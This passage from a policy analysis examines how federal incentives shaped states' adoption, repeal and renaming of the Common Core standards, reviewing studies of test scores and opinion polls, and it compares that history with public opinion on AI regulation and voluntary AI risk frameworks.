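Indiana and South Carolina left Common Core without losing anything, so Oklahoma was punished for leaving without an adequate replacement. The larger cost of leaving was the replacement itself, which WGBH put at tens of millions of dollars for new standards, materials and training. That cost helps to explain why Indiana and South Carolina changed their standards so little.

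Louisiana Governor Bobby Jindal had supported the standards but turned against them, and spent a year fighting the state's schools superintendent over them. In August 2014 he sued the U.S. Department of Education, claiming that its grants and waivers had unlawfully forced states to adopt the standards. A federal judge rejected the claim in September 2015. Louisiana kept much of the standards' content and moved to a test that mixed its own questions with PARCC's.

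The testing consortia lost far more members than the standards did. Education Next counted 45 states that planned to use the consortia's tests in 2011 and 20 in 2016, 14 with Smarter Balanced and six with PARCC. Mike Cohen, the president of Achieve, described this as a compromise in which states with strong opposition kept the standards and dropped the tests. The tests were easy to give up because they were visibly tied to the federal government, teachers and parents disliked them, and a state could buy another test without changing what its schools taught.

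In December 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law confirmed that states could leave the Common Core, and it barred the federal government from making the standards a condition of grants or waivers. The ban came after nearly all the adoptions and the best-known repeals, so its main effect was to prevent later administrations from rewarding adoption with grants, as Race to the Top had done.

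Most states kept some version of the standards after it became illegal for the federal government to reward them for doing so, according to 2017 counts by Abt Associates. Later changes came one state at a time. Florida, which had won a Race to the Top grant, approved a full set of replacement standards in February 2020, a year after Governor Ron DeSantis ordered the Common Core removed. California has kept both the standards and the name. By 2026, the states still using the standards had done so without the original federal incentives for about a decade.

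### Whether the contest coerced states

In 2009, before the contest opened, commenters told the Department of Education that awarding points for common standards would call their voluntary nature into question, and asked it to invite states to adopt them without offering points. The department declined, replying that "common standards" did not mean any particular set and that a state could win a grant without earning points for adopting common standards.

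Adopting the standards earned few points. McNeil (2009), in *Rules Set for $4 Billion 'Race to Top' Contest*, reported that a state's reform agenda, the support of its school districts and its plans for evaluating teachers counted most. Jochim and Lavery therefore go too far when they write that the contest "all but required" adoption. But a contest pays nothing to a state that falls just short, so a state might not want to give up even 10 points. All 16 states that won in the second and third rounds had adopted the standards by the August deadline. That doesn't prove that the points decided the result, since states keen on reform may have scored well on everything else too.

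The contest's final rules did not name the Common Core, but no other standards could earn a state high marks. An early draft did name it. Wilhoit feared that states would resent federal interference and asked Weiss to take the name out. The department did so, which made the programme easier to defend in law. To earn high marks, a state still had to belong to a group that included most states, and the Congressional Research Service found that no other group writing standards was large enough. The contest also let states add 15% of their own material, the same share that the Common Core allowed.

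By the service's list, 27 of the 45 states that adopted the standards never won a grant. Thirteen of those 27 adopted by the August deadline, three weeks before the department announced the second-round winners, so the prospect of a grant may still have motivated them. The 27 are therefore weak evidence that the money did not matter, though they are often cited to show that it didn't.

Some states had reasons other than grant money to adopt the standards. North Dakota and Vermont adopted them without ever applying for a grant. Idaho, Maine, Montana, Washington and Wyoming had applied but adopted the standards only in 2011 or 2012, too late to earn points toward a grant. States could also refuse. Virginia and Nebraska applied for the money but never adopted the standards.

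The waivers put a different kind of pressure on states, because a state that refused one risked penalties under a law it could not satisfy. But Virginia, Texas and Alaska all obtained waivers with their own standards. The Congressional Research Service concluded that courts would generally regard both programmes as voluntary, and the Louisiana ruling was consistent with that view. The evidence fits strong federal steering better than compulsion. The contest probably determined when many states adopted the standards. It may also have determined whether some of them did, but testing that requires a statistical comparison.

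### Separating the money from the tests

The federal reward, the tests, the teacher evaluations and a polarising president all came within about four years. Cheryl Oldham of the US Chamber of Commerce, who had worked for George W. Bush, thought there would have been no backlash under a Republican president, but no one can test that.

Most states adopted the standards in 2010, but hostile bills did not become common until 2013 and 2014, when schools were preparing for the tests and evaluations. This delay fits Patashnik's theory that people organise when a policy's requirements reach them. But the first conservative campaigns began before the tests existed, and they were about federal control. The money seems to have led a small group of committed opponents to campaign against federal control, and the tests later brought them allies who had other objections.

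States' exits from the testing consortia are further but limited evidence that federal money caused the anger. The tests had more direct federal funding than the standards, and more states dropped them. But the tests also had greater consequences for teachers and were cheaper to replace, and either of those could explain the difference.

The repeals also don't show that the states that adopted the standards because of incentives left first. Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina had all applied for Race to the Top grants and won none, but that could be chance. Of the 45 adopters, 27 never won a grant, so three adopters picked at random would all be non-winners about one time in five.

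The history standards of the 1990s met a fierce backlash even though no state had been offered a reward for adopting them, so a standard can provoke a backlash without incentives. States were offered rewards for adopting the Common Core, which also provoked a backlash but largely survived it. These two cases cannot show how often rewards lead to a backlash, or whether the Common Core would have met less opposition if the federal government had stayed out and fewer states had joined.

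## Statistical studies of Common Core's adoption, survival and results

### Whether the grant contest changed what states adopted

Forty-five of the 50 states adopted the Common Core in full, so too few refused for statistics to show much about why a state would. The timing of adoption varied more, and political scientists usually study timing with an event-history model, which estimates a hazard rate, the chance that a state will act in a given period if it has not acted already. According to the Congressional Research Service's adoption dates, 30 of the 50 states had adopted the standards by the contest's deadline of 2 August 2010, a hazard of 60%. Adoption continued more slowly after the deadline. Nine of the remaining 20 states adopted the standards by the end of the year (45%), and six of the last 11 did so over the next two years (55%).

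The full model then relates the hazard to features of each state, such as its politics and what its neighbours have done. *The Common Core State Standards Initiative* (LaVenia, Cohen-Vogel and Lang, 2015) applied this method to states' adoption of the standards. An earlier thesis version with the same title described states seeking grants as "compelled" to adopt by the deadline, which is too strong for a rule worth so few points. Many states adopted shortly before that deadline, which also weakens any model of this kind. When dozens of states act within a few weeks, their order may depend on little more than when their education boards met.

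*Beyond Logit and Probit* (Jones and Branton, 2021) discusses the Cox model, an alternative to the usual methods that does not require researchers to assume how the underlying hazard changes over time. This is useful when a deadline makes the hazard jump, but the number of states still limits the analysis, whichever model researchers use.

Howell's *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top*, published in Education Next, compared states by how they fared in the contest. It tracked whether each state had enacted policies that the contest rewarded, on subjects such as charter schools, data systems and the use of test scores to judge teachers. On average, states had enacted about 10% of these policies between 2001 and 2008, and 68% between 2009 and 2014. The table shows Howell's 2014 figures, which include the District of Columbia, alongside a count of the states that adopted the Common Core.

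| Result in the contest | States | Adopted the Common Core in full | Howell's reform policies adopted by 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Won a grant | 18 | 18 (100%) | 88% |
| Applied but never won | 28 | 25 (89%) | 68% |
| Never applied | 4 | 2 (50%) | 56% |

After allowing for earlier policies and other state characteristics, Howell estimated that winners were 37 percentage points more likely than non-applicants to have enacted a rewarded policy. The gap between losing applicants and non-applicants was about half as large.

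The four states that never applied make a poor control group because they chose not to apply. Alaska's education commissioner cited worries about federal power as a reason to stay out, and a state with those worries would probably have been slow to adopt common standards even without an offer of money. With only four states, one more adopter would also have raised the group's adoption rate from 50% to 75%. The contest also affected the group. Alaska later tied teachers' evaluations to test scores, and its governor defended the rule by pointing to the states that had already done so, all of which had entered the contest. Such copying makes the contest's effect look smaller than it was, while self-selection probably makes it look larger.

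To check whether the winners were already more inclined to reform, Howell also tracked three similar policies that the contest did not reward, including tougher graduation requirements. Winners were more likely to adopt those too, but the link between winning and adoption was more than twice as strong for the rewarded policies. Part of the 37-point gap, perhaps close to half, may therefore reflect a general inclination to reform.

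The behaviour of losing states is better evidence that the offer of grants mattered. These states were 31 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy they had promised in their applications than one they had not, although they may have promised what they already planned to do. Illinois passed its main reforms while trying to win, well before it received any money. California never won and revoked none of the policies it had enacted for its bids. A contest can therefore lead some participants to adopt policies because of the incentive without ever paying them, and a count of grant winners will miss these adopters.

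Teacher evaluation shows a similar pattern. *The Innovation and Diffusion of Teacher Evaluation Reform*, a conference paper, found that ten of the 19 winners had new evaluation systems by the year of their award. Seven adopted them later, and two still had none by 2014–15. The paper's event-history analysis linked the contest to adoption, but the late adopters suggest that other factors also influenced it.

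### How many states kept the law, the name and the content

Even counts of legal repeals differ. Jochim and Lavery reported in 2015 that five states had rescinded the standards, while Abt Associates counted eight in 2017. Arold and Shakeel (2021), in *The Unintended Effects of the Common Core State Standards on Non-Targeted Subjects*, count four: Florida, Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina. Their main source was the standards' official website, run by the two associations that had organised the project. Those associations had little reason to remove a state from the list of adopters for rewriting the standards under a new title.

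No one seems to have counted name changes separately from changes to the text. Abt's figures imply that between 17 and 38 adopters could still have been using the Common Core name in 2017, depending on how many of the states that changed the text also changed the title. The number could even be below 17, since Illinois changed the name but not the wording.

About 37 adopters kept the English content largely intact. This total adds the 17 adopters that Abt counted as unchanged to the 20 revised sets of standards that fully met Achieve's criteria in English. The equivalent total for mathematics is at most 29, because half of the 24 revised sets fell short on modelling. Both totals are rough because they combine counts by different organisations.

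| What survived | Adopters, out of 46 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal status | 38 in 2017, or 42 in 2021 | Abt; Arold and Shakeel |
| Name | Between 17 and 38 in 2017 | Range implied by Abt's figures |
| English content | About 37 in 2017 | Abt and Achieve combined |
| Mathematics content | At most 29 in 2017 | Abt and Achieve combined |

The later legal count is higher even though Florida left between the two counts, so the difference must come from definitions. The table also only partly supports the idea that the content of standards outlasts their names. The content probably did in English, but many states changed some of the mathematics.

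States also kept high standards for passing their tests. In Education Next's *Despite retreat from Common Core, states set high proficiency standards for students*, Hamlin and Peterson graded states on how closely their definition of a proficient student matched that of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for students or schools. Seventeen states earned an A in 2017, including Oklahoma, which had repealed the Common Core three years earlier.

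Some evidence suggests that the standards reached classrooms. The Common Core called for more factual reading, and Brookings' *Reading and Math in the Common Core Era* reported that teachers' preference for fiction shrank. Between 2011 and 2015, the gap in favour of fiction fell from 25 percentage points to eight among fourth-grade teachers, and from 34 points to 16 among eighth-grade teachers. These are national trends with no comparison group, so something else may have contributed.

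Federal law may have helped the Common Core's content last. The 2015 law that ended federal rewards for adopting the standards also required states to show that their standards matched the entry requirements of their public universities. As The Conversation pointed out, states that kept the Common Core had nothing to change, while a state that replaced it had to show that its new standards qualified, with federal funds at stake. In the earlier model, this requirement is an exit cost that remained after the reward ended.

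### What happened to test scores

Bleiberg's *Does the Common Core Have a Common Effect?* compared states that introduced the standards in classrooms early with those that did so later. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change in scores from the other's. If scores rose by three points in the early states and one point in the late ones, the estimated effect would be two points, assuming the groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The John Locke Foundation (2021), whose website was critical of the standards, quoted the main result as a gain of 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and no detectable effect in reading. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile nationally to between the 52nd and 54th.

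Bleiberg found gains for economically advantaged students but no effect for disadvantaged ones. Ujifusa (2021) notes in *How New Common Core Research Connects to Biden's Plans for Children* that the study separated the two groups by eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches, an imprecise measure of poverty. The study also covered only states whose earlier standards had been weak, and its data ended in 2013.

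Song and colleagues reached a less favourable result by comparing states whose old standards were weaker than the Common Core or unlike it, and which therefore had the most to change, with states that had less to change. Chalkbeat's *Nearly a decade later, did the Common Core work?* (2019) reported the first version of the study, in which the standards appeared to have caused modest declines in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics by 2017. The published version, *Did States' Adoption of More Rigorous Standards Lead to Improved Student Achievement?* (Song, Garet and colleagues, 2022), used a comparative interrupted time series, which projects each group's past trend forward and compares how far each group departs from it. Using scores from 1990 to 2017, Song and colleagues found small effects in mathematics that were generally not statistically significant, and a small but significant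 decline in fourth-grade reading.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- Bleiberg started the clock when the standards reached classrooms, while Song and colleagues started it when states adopted them.
- Bleiberg's data ended in 2013, before most states introduced the new tests, while Song's ran to 2017.
- Bleiberg left out states that later dropped the standards. If those states had the roughest introductions, leaving them out would raise the estimate.
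- Song's comparison would miss any effect that was the same in every adopting state. Bleiberg's could detect such an effect, but only until the late states caught up.

Both could therefore be right if mathematics scores rose slightly at first and the gain then faded. Song found that the negative effects tended to grow over time and told Chalkbeat that she had no good hypothesis for why. A difficult introduction might explain a poor start but would not obviously explain effects that worsened. Morgan Polikoff, who co-directed the research centre that released the first version, called the question of whether the standards worked "more or less impossible to answer".

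Arold and Shakeel compared adopters with the eight states that never adopted the standards or later dropped them. In English and mathematics they found effects between zero and modestly positive, and they suspected that earlier studies had, if anything, overestimated the benefits. Their main finding was that students who had spent their whole school career under the standards scored 0.08 standard deviations lower in science and social studies, which the Common Core left out. They equated this loss to more than a quarter of a school year, and it was largest among disadvantaged students. Teachers also reported spending less time on those subjects, which may explain the losses. The comparison group is a weakness because half of its states had used the Common Core for a time, though Arold and Shakeel also tested a version that counted those states as adopters.

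### Whether weak results cost the standards their defenders

The revolt against Common Core was over before anyone had measured the standards' results well, so poor results did not cause it. States passed the best-known repeals in 2014, but Chalkbeat described research on the results as almost non-existent before April 2019. Florida's governor had ordered the standards removed shortly before then.

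The lack of evidence may have hurt supporters more than the later findings did, because they had no proven gains to cite while legislators were debating repeal. The Center for American Progress' *Lessons From State Performance on NAEP* (2015) argued that states more committed to standards-based reform had made larger gains, but it called its analysis "anecdotal and impressionistic". Opponents also used NAEP scores when the scores supported their case, as in Pioneer Institute's *The Common Core Debacle*, which drew on the 2019 results.

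The disappointing studies had not led to a new round of repeals by 2021, according to Arold and Shakeel's count. One reason may be that organisations had built their work around the standards. Rowan and White, listed in the American Educational Research Association's *Trending Topic Research File*, describe a network of about 3,200 organisations that arose to spread the Common Core and supply matching tests, materials and training. There was also no evidence that repealing the standards would help students, according to Bleiberg.

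Weak results may matter more for the next set of standards. In 2014 Bleiberg co-wrote a defence of the Common Core, but in 2021 he told Ujifusa that he would be "pretty cautious about another top-down reform effort".

### Whether incentive-dependent adopters left first

No study isolates the effect of the incentives on later repeal. The closest is *Diffusion of Revocation* (Napier, 2014), an undergraduate thesis at the College of William and Mary that examined 57 bills to condemn or revoke the standards in 26 states between 2011 and 2013. The chance that a state with no earlier bill of this kind would have its first rose from 16% in 2011 to 19% in 2012 and 29% in 2013.

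Napier suggested that some states may have adopted the standards only to meet a criterion in a grant application, then turned away from them after a low score. States with higher scores in the contest had fewer hostile bills. The thesis calls the effect very small, but its estimate is for a single point on a 500-point scale. A score 100 points higher implies that the odds of a hostile bill in a given month are about half as large. The evidence is weaker for a state's first hostile bill. States that already liked this kind of reform may also have scored higher, so the result is consistent with shallow commitment but doesn't show that money caused it.

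Other factors had larger estimated effects. The odds of a first hostile bill were about five times as high under a Republican legislature, and roughly 73% lower where at least half the members of the body that adopted the standards were elected. Hostile bills were also more common where such bills had already been introduced in neighbouring states, although this pattern was unclear for first bills alone.

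Winning a Race to the Top grant made almost no difference to whether a state was still using the testing consortia's tests. Eight of the 19 winners (42%) were, as were 13 of the 32 non-winners (41%). Edgerton (2016), in *Was Race to the Top Too Much of a Race?*, took the consortia as a sign that the money had backfired, because only eight of the 21 states still using their tests had won a grant. But there were far fewer winners to begin with.

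Seven states adopted the standards with no chance of earning points in the contest for doing so, either because they never applied or because they adopted too late. None of the seven is among the four states that Arold and Shakeel count as having left. This fits the idea that states that adopted because of the incentive leave first, but it is weak evidence. If four of the 45 adopters had left at random, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of the seven was among them.

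Florida won a grant, so adding it to the three states that repealed the standards in 2014 makes the comparison of winners with non-winners even less decisive. By this count, too few states left the Common Core for either comparison to be conclusive.

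## Opinion surveys and wording experiments on Common Core and AI rules

### How fast support for the Common Core fell

Pollsters could ask thousands of people about the Common Core every year, whereas only 50 states could adopt or drop it. The longest series of surveys comes from the journal Education Next, which polls a representative sample of 4,000 to 5,000 American adults and interviews additional teachers and parents. From 2014, Education Next told respondents that the standards were the same across states and that states would use them to hold schools accountable. It then asked whether people supported using the Common Core in their own state.

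The table combines figures from Education Next's *No Common Opinion on the Common Core* and *The 2017 EdNext Poll on School Reform* (2017). Each cell gives the percentage in support, then the percentage opposed. The remaining respondents took no side.

| Group | 2013 | 2014 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | 65 / 13 | 53 / 26 | 41 / 38 |
| Republicans | 57 / 16 | 43 / 37 | 32 / 51 |
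| Democrats | 64 / 10 | 63 / 17 | 49 / 28 |
| Teachers | 76 / 12 | 46 / 40 | 45 / 44 |

Support for Common Core fell fastest among teachers. Between 2013 and 2014, it fell by 34 points among Republican teachers and 14 among Republicans in general, and by 15 points among Democratic teachers and one among Democrats in general. Being a teacher was therefore associated with an extra fall of 14 to 20 points, about the same as the extra 13 to 19 points associated with being a Republican. This is evidence against accounts that attribute the revolt to conservatives alone.

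In a 2014 PDK/Gallup poll that Education Next cites, 76% of teachers supported the goals of the Common Core, but only 9% supported using the new test scores to evaluate teachers.

Part of the drop between 2013 and 2014 may come from a change in the question. An earlier version, in Education Next's *Latest Results on Common Core and Other Issues*, asked about "adoption" of the standards and did not describe them as the same across states. But adding that description is unlikely to have reduced Republican support, because 68% of Republicans supported standards described this way when the question did not name the Common Core.

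Other changes of wording had large effects. Education Next's *Why Do Two Good Polls Get Different Results?* compares three questions from 2015:

- With the sentence about holding schools accountable, 49% supported the Common Core and 35% opposed it.
- Without that sentence, 39% supported it and 37% opposed it.
- PDK/Gallup asked whether local teachers should use the standards to guide what they teach. Only 24% were in favour and 54% were against.

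The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the standards, had called Education Next's wording "answer-skewing", and the ten-point effect of the accountability sentence gives that complaint some support. Education Next interpreted the result to mean that some people liked common standards as a way to judge schools but did not want them to direct lessons. AI frameworks may benefit from the same distinction, since they mostly direct companies' work and few voters would think they changed their own lives.

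The public also liked testing more than the revolt suggests. In 2017, nearly two thirds supported the federal requirement to test students every year in grades three to eight, and only 24% opposed it. Among teachers, 52% were opposed. Anger about tests thus came from teachers and a minority of parents, but legislators still heard from them. A backlash needs enough people who care strongly, and average public opinion is a poor measure of that.

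### How quickly opinion split by party

In 2012, Republicans and Democrats showed no discernible difference in their support for Common Core, according to Education Next's *EdStat*. The gap was seven points in 2013 and 20 in 2014. Most of it opened within about a year after the Republican National Committee condemned the standards in April 2013.

Marchitello (2014), in *Politics Threaten Efforts to Improve K-12 Education*, argues that politicians and journalists created the opposition to the Common Core. News articles linking the standards with words such as "federal" and "controversy" multiplied in 2012, and Google searches for the standards jumped afterwards. Among voters who knew of the standards, support was 72% in Achieve's polls of 2011 and 2012 and still 69% in November 2013.

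This order of events is suggestive, but schools were also introducing the standards in those years, which could have led to both the articles and the searches. Marchitello worked for the Center for American Progress, which, like Achieve, favoured the standards.

Some Republican leaders also turned against Common Core late. Louisiana's Governor Bobby Jindal praised the standards in January 2012 and came out against them in May 2014. Oklahoma's Governor Mary Fallin signed her state's repeal on 5 June 2014, while Education Next was conducting that year's survey. By then Republican support had fallen to about 43%, so both governors may have followed their voters at least as much as they led them.

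Party loyalty explains even less of the shift among Democrats. Education Week (2015) reported that in PDK/Gallup polls, the share of Democrats who wanted local teachers to use the standards fell from 53% in 2014 to 35% in 2015. The Obama administration still backed the standards, but most states were switching to the new tests in the 2014–15 school year.

In 2017, Education Next tested the effect of a leader's position by telling a random half of its sample that President Trump opposed the Common Core. Republican opposition rose by five points, while Democrats' views did not change significantly. Telling respondents Trump's position on charter schools raised Republican support for them by 15 points. Most Republicans had probably made up their minds about the Common Core by then, so the experiment came too late to measure how much leaders had influenced them in 2013.

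In an earlier version of the experiment, in 2009, hearing President Obama's position moved both Democrats and Republicans towards it on charter schools, vouchers and merit pay for teachers. In 2010, it no longer moved Republicans towards his position, and on merit pay it moved them 12 points away. Most states adopted the Common Core that same year, with his administration's encouragement. A sponsor who increases support for a standard when a government announces it can reduce that support by the time people have to use it.

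Support for Common Core later recovered to 50% in 2019, and among Republicans it rose from 32% to 46% in two years, according to Education Next's *Public Support Grows for Higher Teacher Pay and Expanded School Choice*. A Republican president and less news coverage may both have helped. Most states had kept some version of the standards through the years of lowest support, when about as many people opposed them as supported them.

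### Removing the name from the question

Starting in 2014, Education Next asked a random half of its respondents the usual question and asked the other half the same question without the words "Common Core".

| Year | Support with the name | Support without it | Difference (points) | Difference among Republicans (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 53% | 68% | 15 | 25 |
| 2016 | 42% | 56% | 14 | 17 |
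| 2017 | 41% | 61% | 20 | 32 |
| 2019 | 50% | 66% | 16 | About 20 |

The last Republican figure is an estimate based on a report by K-12 Dive, an education news site, that the gap between the parties almost disappeared when the question left out the name "Common Core".

When survey questions left out the name "Common Core", Republicans supported common standards about as much as Democrats did in 2014, and slightly more in 2017 (64% versus 61%). The partisan disagreement was therefore about the label, and a state that changed the label could hope to avoid much of it. This is good evidence that renaming can protect a standard, an idea supported until now mainly by what states did.

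The experiment is weaker evidence that people liked the content of the standards, because neither group read them. People who heard the version that didn't name Common Core were judging the general idea that states should share standards and use them to hold schools to account. That idea is easy to agree with, and a parent could support it but still hate the mathematics homework.

Support for the unnamed standards also fell substantially. Education Next's *Ten-year Trends in Public Opinion From the EdNext Poll* excludes people who took no side, so its percentages are higher than those above. On that measure, support for the Common Core by name fell from 90% in 2012 to 50% in 2016. The Cato Institute noted that support for the same standards without the name fell from 92% to 66%. If those figures are comparable, about two thirds of the fall (26 of 40 points) would have happened even without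 the name.

Between 2014 and 2015, support for the standards fell by 16 points when the question described them without naming the Common Core, and by about nine points when it named them. Some people may have recognised the Common Core from the description, and others may have turned against standards of this kind after a year of argument about the Common Core. Either way, Marchitello's 2014 claim that support for the principles had held constant was soon out of date.

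The name mattered least to teachers, who knew the standards best. Among teachers with an opinion in 2016, 44% supported the Common Core, and 50% supported the standards when the question left out the name. Renaming the standards could calm voters, but it did little for teachers who disliked how the standards changed their daily work.

### False beliefs about the standards

By mid-2014, only 43% of the public had heard of the Common Core, compared with 89% of teachers. Three states had repealed it or were about to, so a standard can face serious backlash even when most people have never heard of it.

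Among those who had heard of Common Core, 64% wrongly believed that the federal government required every state to use the standards, and 85% wrongly believed that the government would receive detailed data on individual students' test results. Supporters and opponents did not differ significantly on either belief, but 64% of supporters and only 30% of opponents correctly thought that local districts could still choose their own textbooks and materials.

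This is some of the best evidence on whether the federal incentives caused the anger. If believing that Washington had forced the standards on states was enough to turn people against them, that belief should have been more common among opponents. Apparently many people thought the standards were compulsory and supported them anyway. The two sides differed in whether they expected to lose control of their own schools. The evidence is limited because two people can share a belief but care about it to very different degrees, and opponents may have assumed the worst about textbooks only after taking a side.

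Fairleigh Dickinson University polled 964 people by telephone. The Week's *40 percent of Americans disapprove of Common Core standards* reported that 44% of them wrongly thought the standards included sex education. More than half thought the standards covered at least two subjects that they did not, such as evolution or global warming, according to The Columbian's *Common Core standards widely misunderstood, research finds* (2015). Supporters made these mistakes too, and the people who said they paid the most attention made them most often.

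FutureEd's *Myth, Reality and the Common Core* describes an experiment that tried to correct such beliefs. Morgan Polikoff and two educational psychologists gave people a short text that stated a common misconception, denied it and presented the evidence. One passage explained that the government had used Race to the Top to encourage states to adopt the standards but had not required any to do so. People's beliefs became more accurate, and their support for the standards rose. A week later, their beliefs were still more accurate than before they read the text.

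The text mentioned the federal incentive, and support still increased. People may mind an incentive less than something they mistake for an order. However, the text corrected several misconceptions at once, so the experiment cannot show which correction increased support.

### Who drove the argument on Twitter

Jonathan Supovitz, an education researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues analysed nearly one million tweets about the Common Core that about 190,000 people wrote from September 2013 to April 2016. They mapped who retweeted and mentioned whom, and found three factions: supporters, opponents who worked in education, and opponents from outside it.

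The three were about equally active in the first six months. Two years later, opponents from outside education produced more than 75% of the activity, and supporters produced less than 10%. Most of the leading voices were individual activists, not professional advocacy groups. The Patriot Journalist Network, a loose group of conservative activists, used software that posted messages from the accounts of members who had agreed to it, so one message could look like many people's independent opinions. At its peak, the network generated almost a quarter of the tweets about the Common Core, according to Penn GSE, Supovitz's graduate school.

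Supovitz calls the Common Core dispute a "proxy war" over issues such as the federal role in education, children's data, testing and business profits from schools. Some opponents described the standards as government intrusion, which appealed to conservatives, while others described them as an experiment on children, which appealed to liberals. A standard that touches on many existing disputes can draw opposition from people who otherwise disagree.

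It is less clear that Twitter changed many minds. Teachers' support fell sharply between the 2013 and 2014 surveys, but the three factions on Twitter were still about equal in early 2014, so the outside opponents came to dominate after much of that fall. Almost 95% of participants posted fewer than ten tweets in any six months. The study measures who was most vocal, and legislators may have mistaken that for public opinion. Supovitz concludes that supporters badly lost the political argument online but still "won the policy war", because many states renamed the standards and kept using them.

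### What Americans want from AI rules

Polls about AI mostly ask about rules in general, and the parties largely agree on those. In *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, Cawley (2026) reported support from 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The figures come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's report *The AI Safety Majority*, whose title strongly suggests that it favors AI safety rules. The measures it discussed included a guaranteed off switch and safety tests before release.

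Other polls point in the same direction. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, fewer than two in ten expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, the Miami Herald reported. Majorities in both parties thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

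A question that mentions a drawback is a harder test of support for AI rules. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most chose the rules. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it. The firm found much the same in a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters.

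*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In the survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.

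Low confidence in the government is hard to interpret, because a person might expect too many rules, too few or bad ones. The wording of the question also matters. In March 2025, 44% of people trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not (Pew Research Center, 2025). The year before, 62% had lacked confidence in the government, but the difference is probably due more to the wording than to increased optimism.

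The party figures changed much more than the total. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives, for each year, the share with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

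Republicans were more doubtful about the government than Democrats by 16 points in 2024, but less doubtful by 13 points in 2026. The obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. This 29-point swing is larger than the one that divided the parties over the Common Core between 2012 and 2014, though it concerns trust in whoever is in power rather than views of any standard.

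AI rules are in a position close to the Common Core's before the revolt against it, with broad agreement on the idea and a sponsor that one party distrusts. General polls on AI are therefore less reassuring than they look. When a poll asked about common standards without using the Common Core name, 68% of Americans supported them in the middle of the backlash. Polls on "AI regulation" likewise don't measure how people would react to a particular framework after a year of campaigning against it.

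The NIST framework has the advantage of being hard to associate with one president. Congress called for it under Trump, NIST released it under Biden, and Trump's White House later ordered changes. Opponents would therefore have trouble coining a name like "Obamacore" for it. A revision clearly identified with one administration would be easier to attack.

International standards may be more exposed to backlash than domestic ones. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, voters largely agreed that AI needed regulation but split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone. If a state rewarded companies for an ISO certificate, opponents could object to outside control, much as critics of the Common Core objected to control from Washington.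 A domestic framework would avoid that objection.

### Ballots and a lawsuit

People have also begun to act on their worries about AI. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The Annenberg survey found that Americans opposed having data centres near them, according to The Brighter Side of News.

These votes show that people angry about AI can organise and win. They do not measure national opinion, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. They were also about data centres, not how companies manage the risks of their models. Patashnik's theory predicts this, since a data centre puts a visible burden on its neighbours and a risk management framework does not.

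On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. A few determined organisations can bring a lawsuit, so this one is weak evidence of public opinion. It does show that some of the most committed critics want restrictions that go far beyond the commitments in any voluntary framework.

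### Anger at missing rules

Common Core's opponents wanted to get rid of a standard, whereas most public unease about AI comes from the belief that the technology is moving too fast and the government has done too little. Neither the data centre votes nor the lawsuit targeted a risk management framework. The public is therefore most likely to complain that such a framework is too weak, and people who think so will ask for a mandate. That would differ from the Common Core backlash, although a mandate could make the voluntary framework irrelevant.

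Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, argues that voluntary rules present the government as a partner of companies rather than an enforcer, and doubts that this can reassure a public with so little confidence in either the government or companies. When the administration set up a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026, some critics called it toothless, and others in the policy community asked Congress to make it compulsory.

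However, the polls don't show whether people who want stricter rules would accept a voluntary framework backed by contracts or legal protection, either as a substitute or as a first step. They also don't rule out a revolt by the people who have to comply. In 2013, teachers supported the Common Core about as much as anyone, but they turned against it when it had consequences for their own jobs. The nearest equivalents for AI are the engineers, compliance staff and small suppliers who must produce the paperwork, and a poll of the general public won't measure their views.

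The reward for following a framework could also become more unpopular than the framework itself. Race to the Top gave states money, and no parent lost anything directly when a state won a grant, but a safe harbour helps a company defeat a claim by someone who may have suffered real harm. About six in ten Americans already doubt that AI companies will behave responsibly. If a sympathetic victim loses in court because a company followed a recognised framework, the public could turn against the safe harbour law, even while it wants more regulation of AI.

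## Comparison cases from cybersecurity, building, health records and science teaching

We can't tell from the Common Core's history how much of the anger came from federal money. Other American standards spread with a different mix of rewards and burdens. In 2014, NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework for companies. Cities and states required their own buildings to earn a private green building certificate. The 2009 stimulus law that funded Race to the Top also paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. Achieve, which had helped lead the push for the Common Core, later worked with states on science standards, but states received no federal reward for adopting them.

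### A cybersecurity framework that companies could ignore

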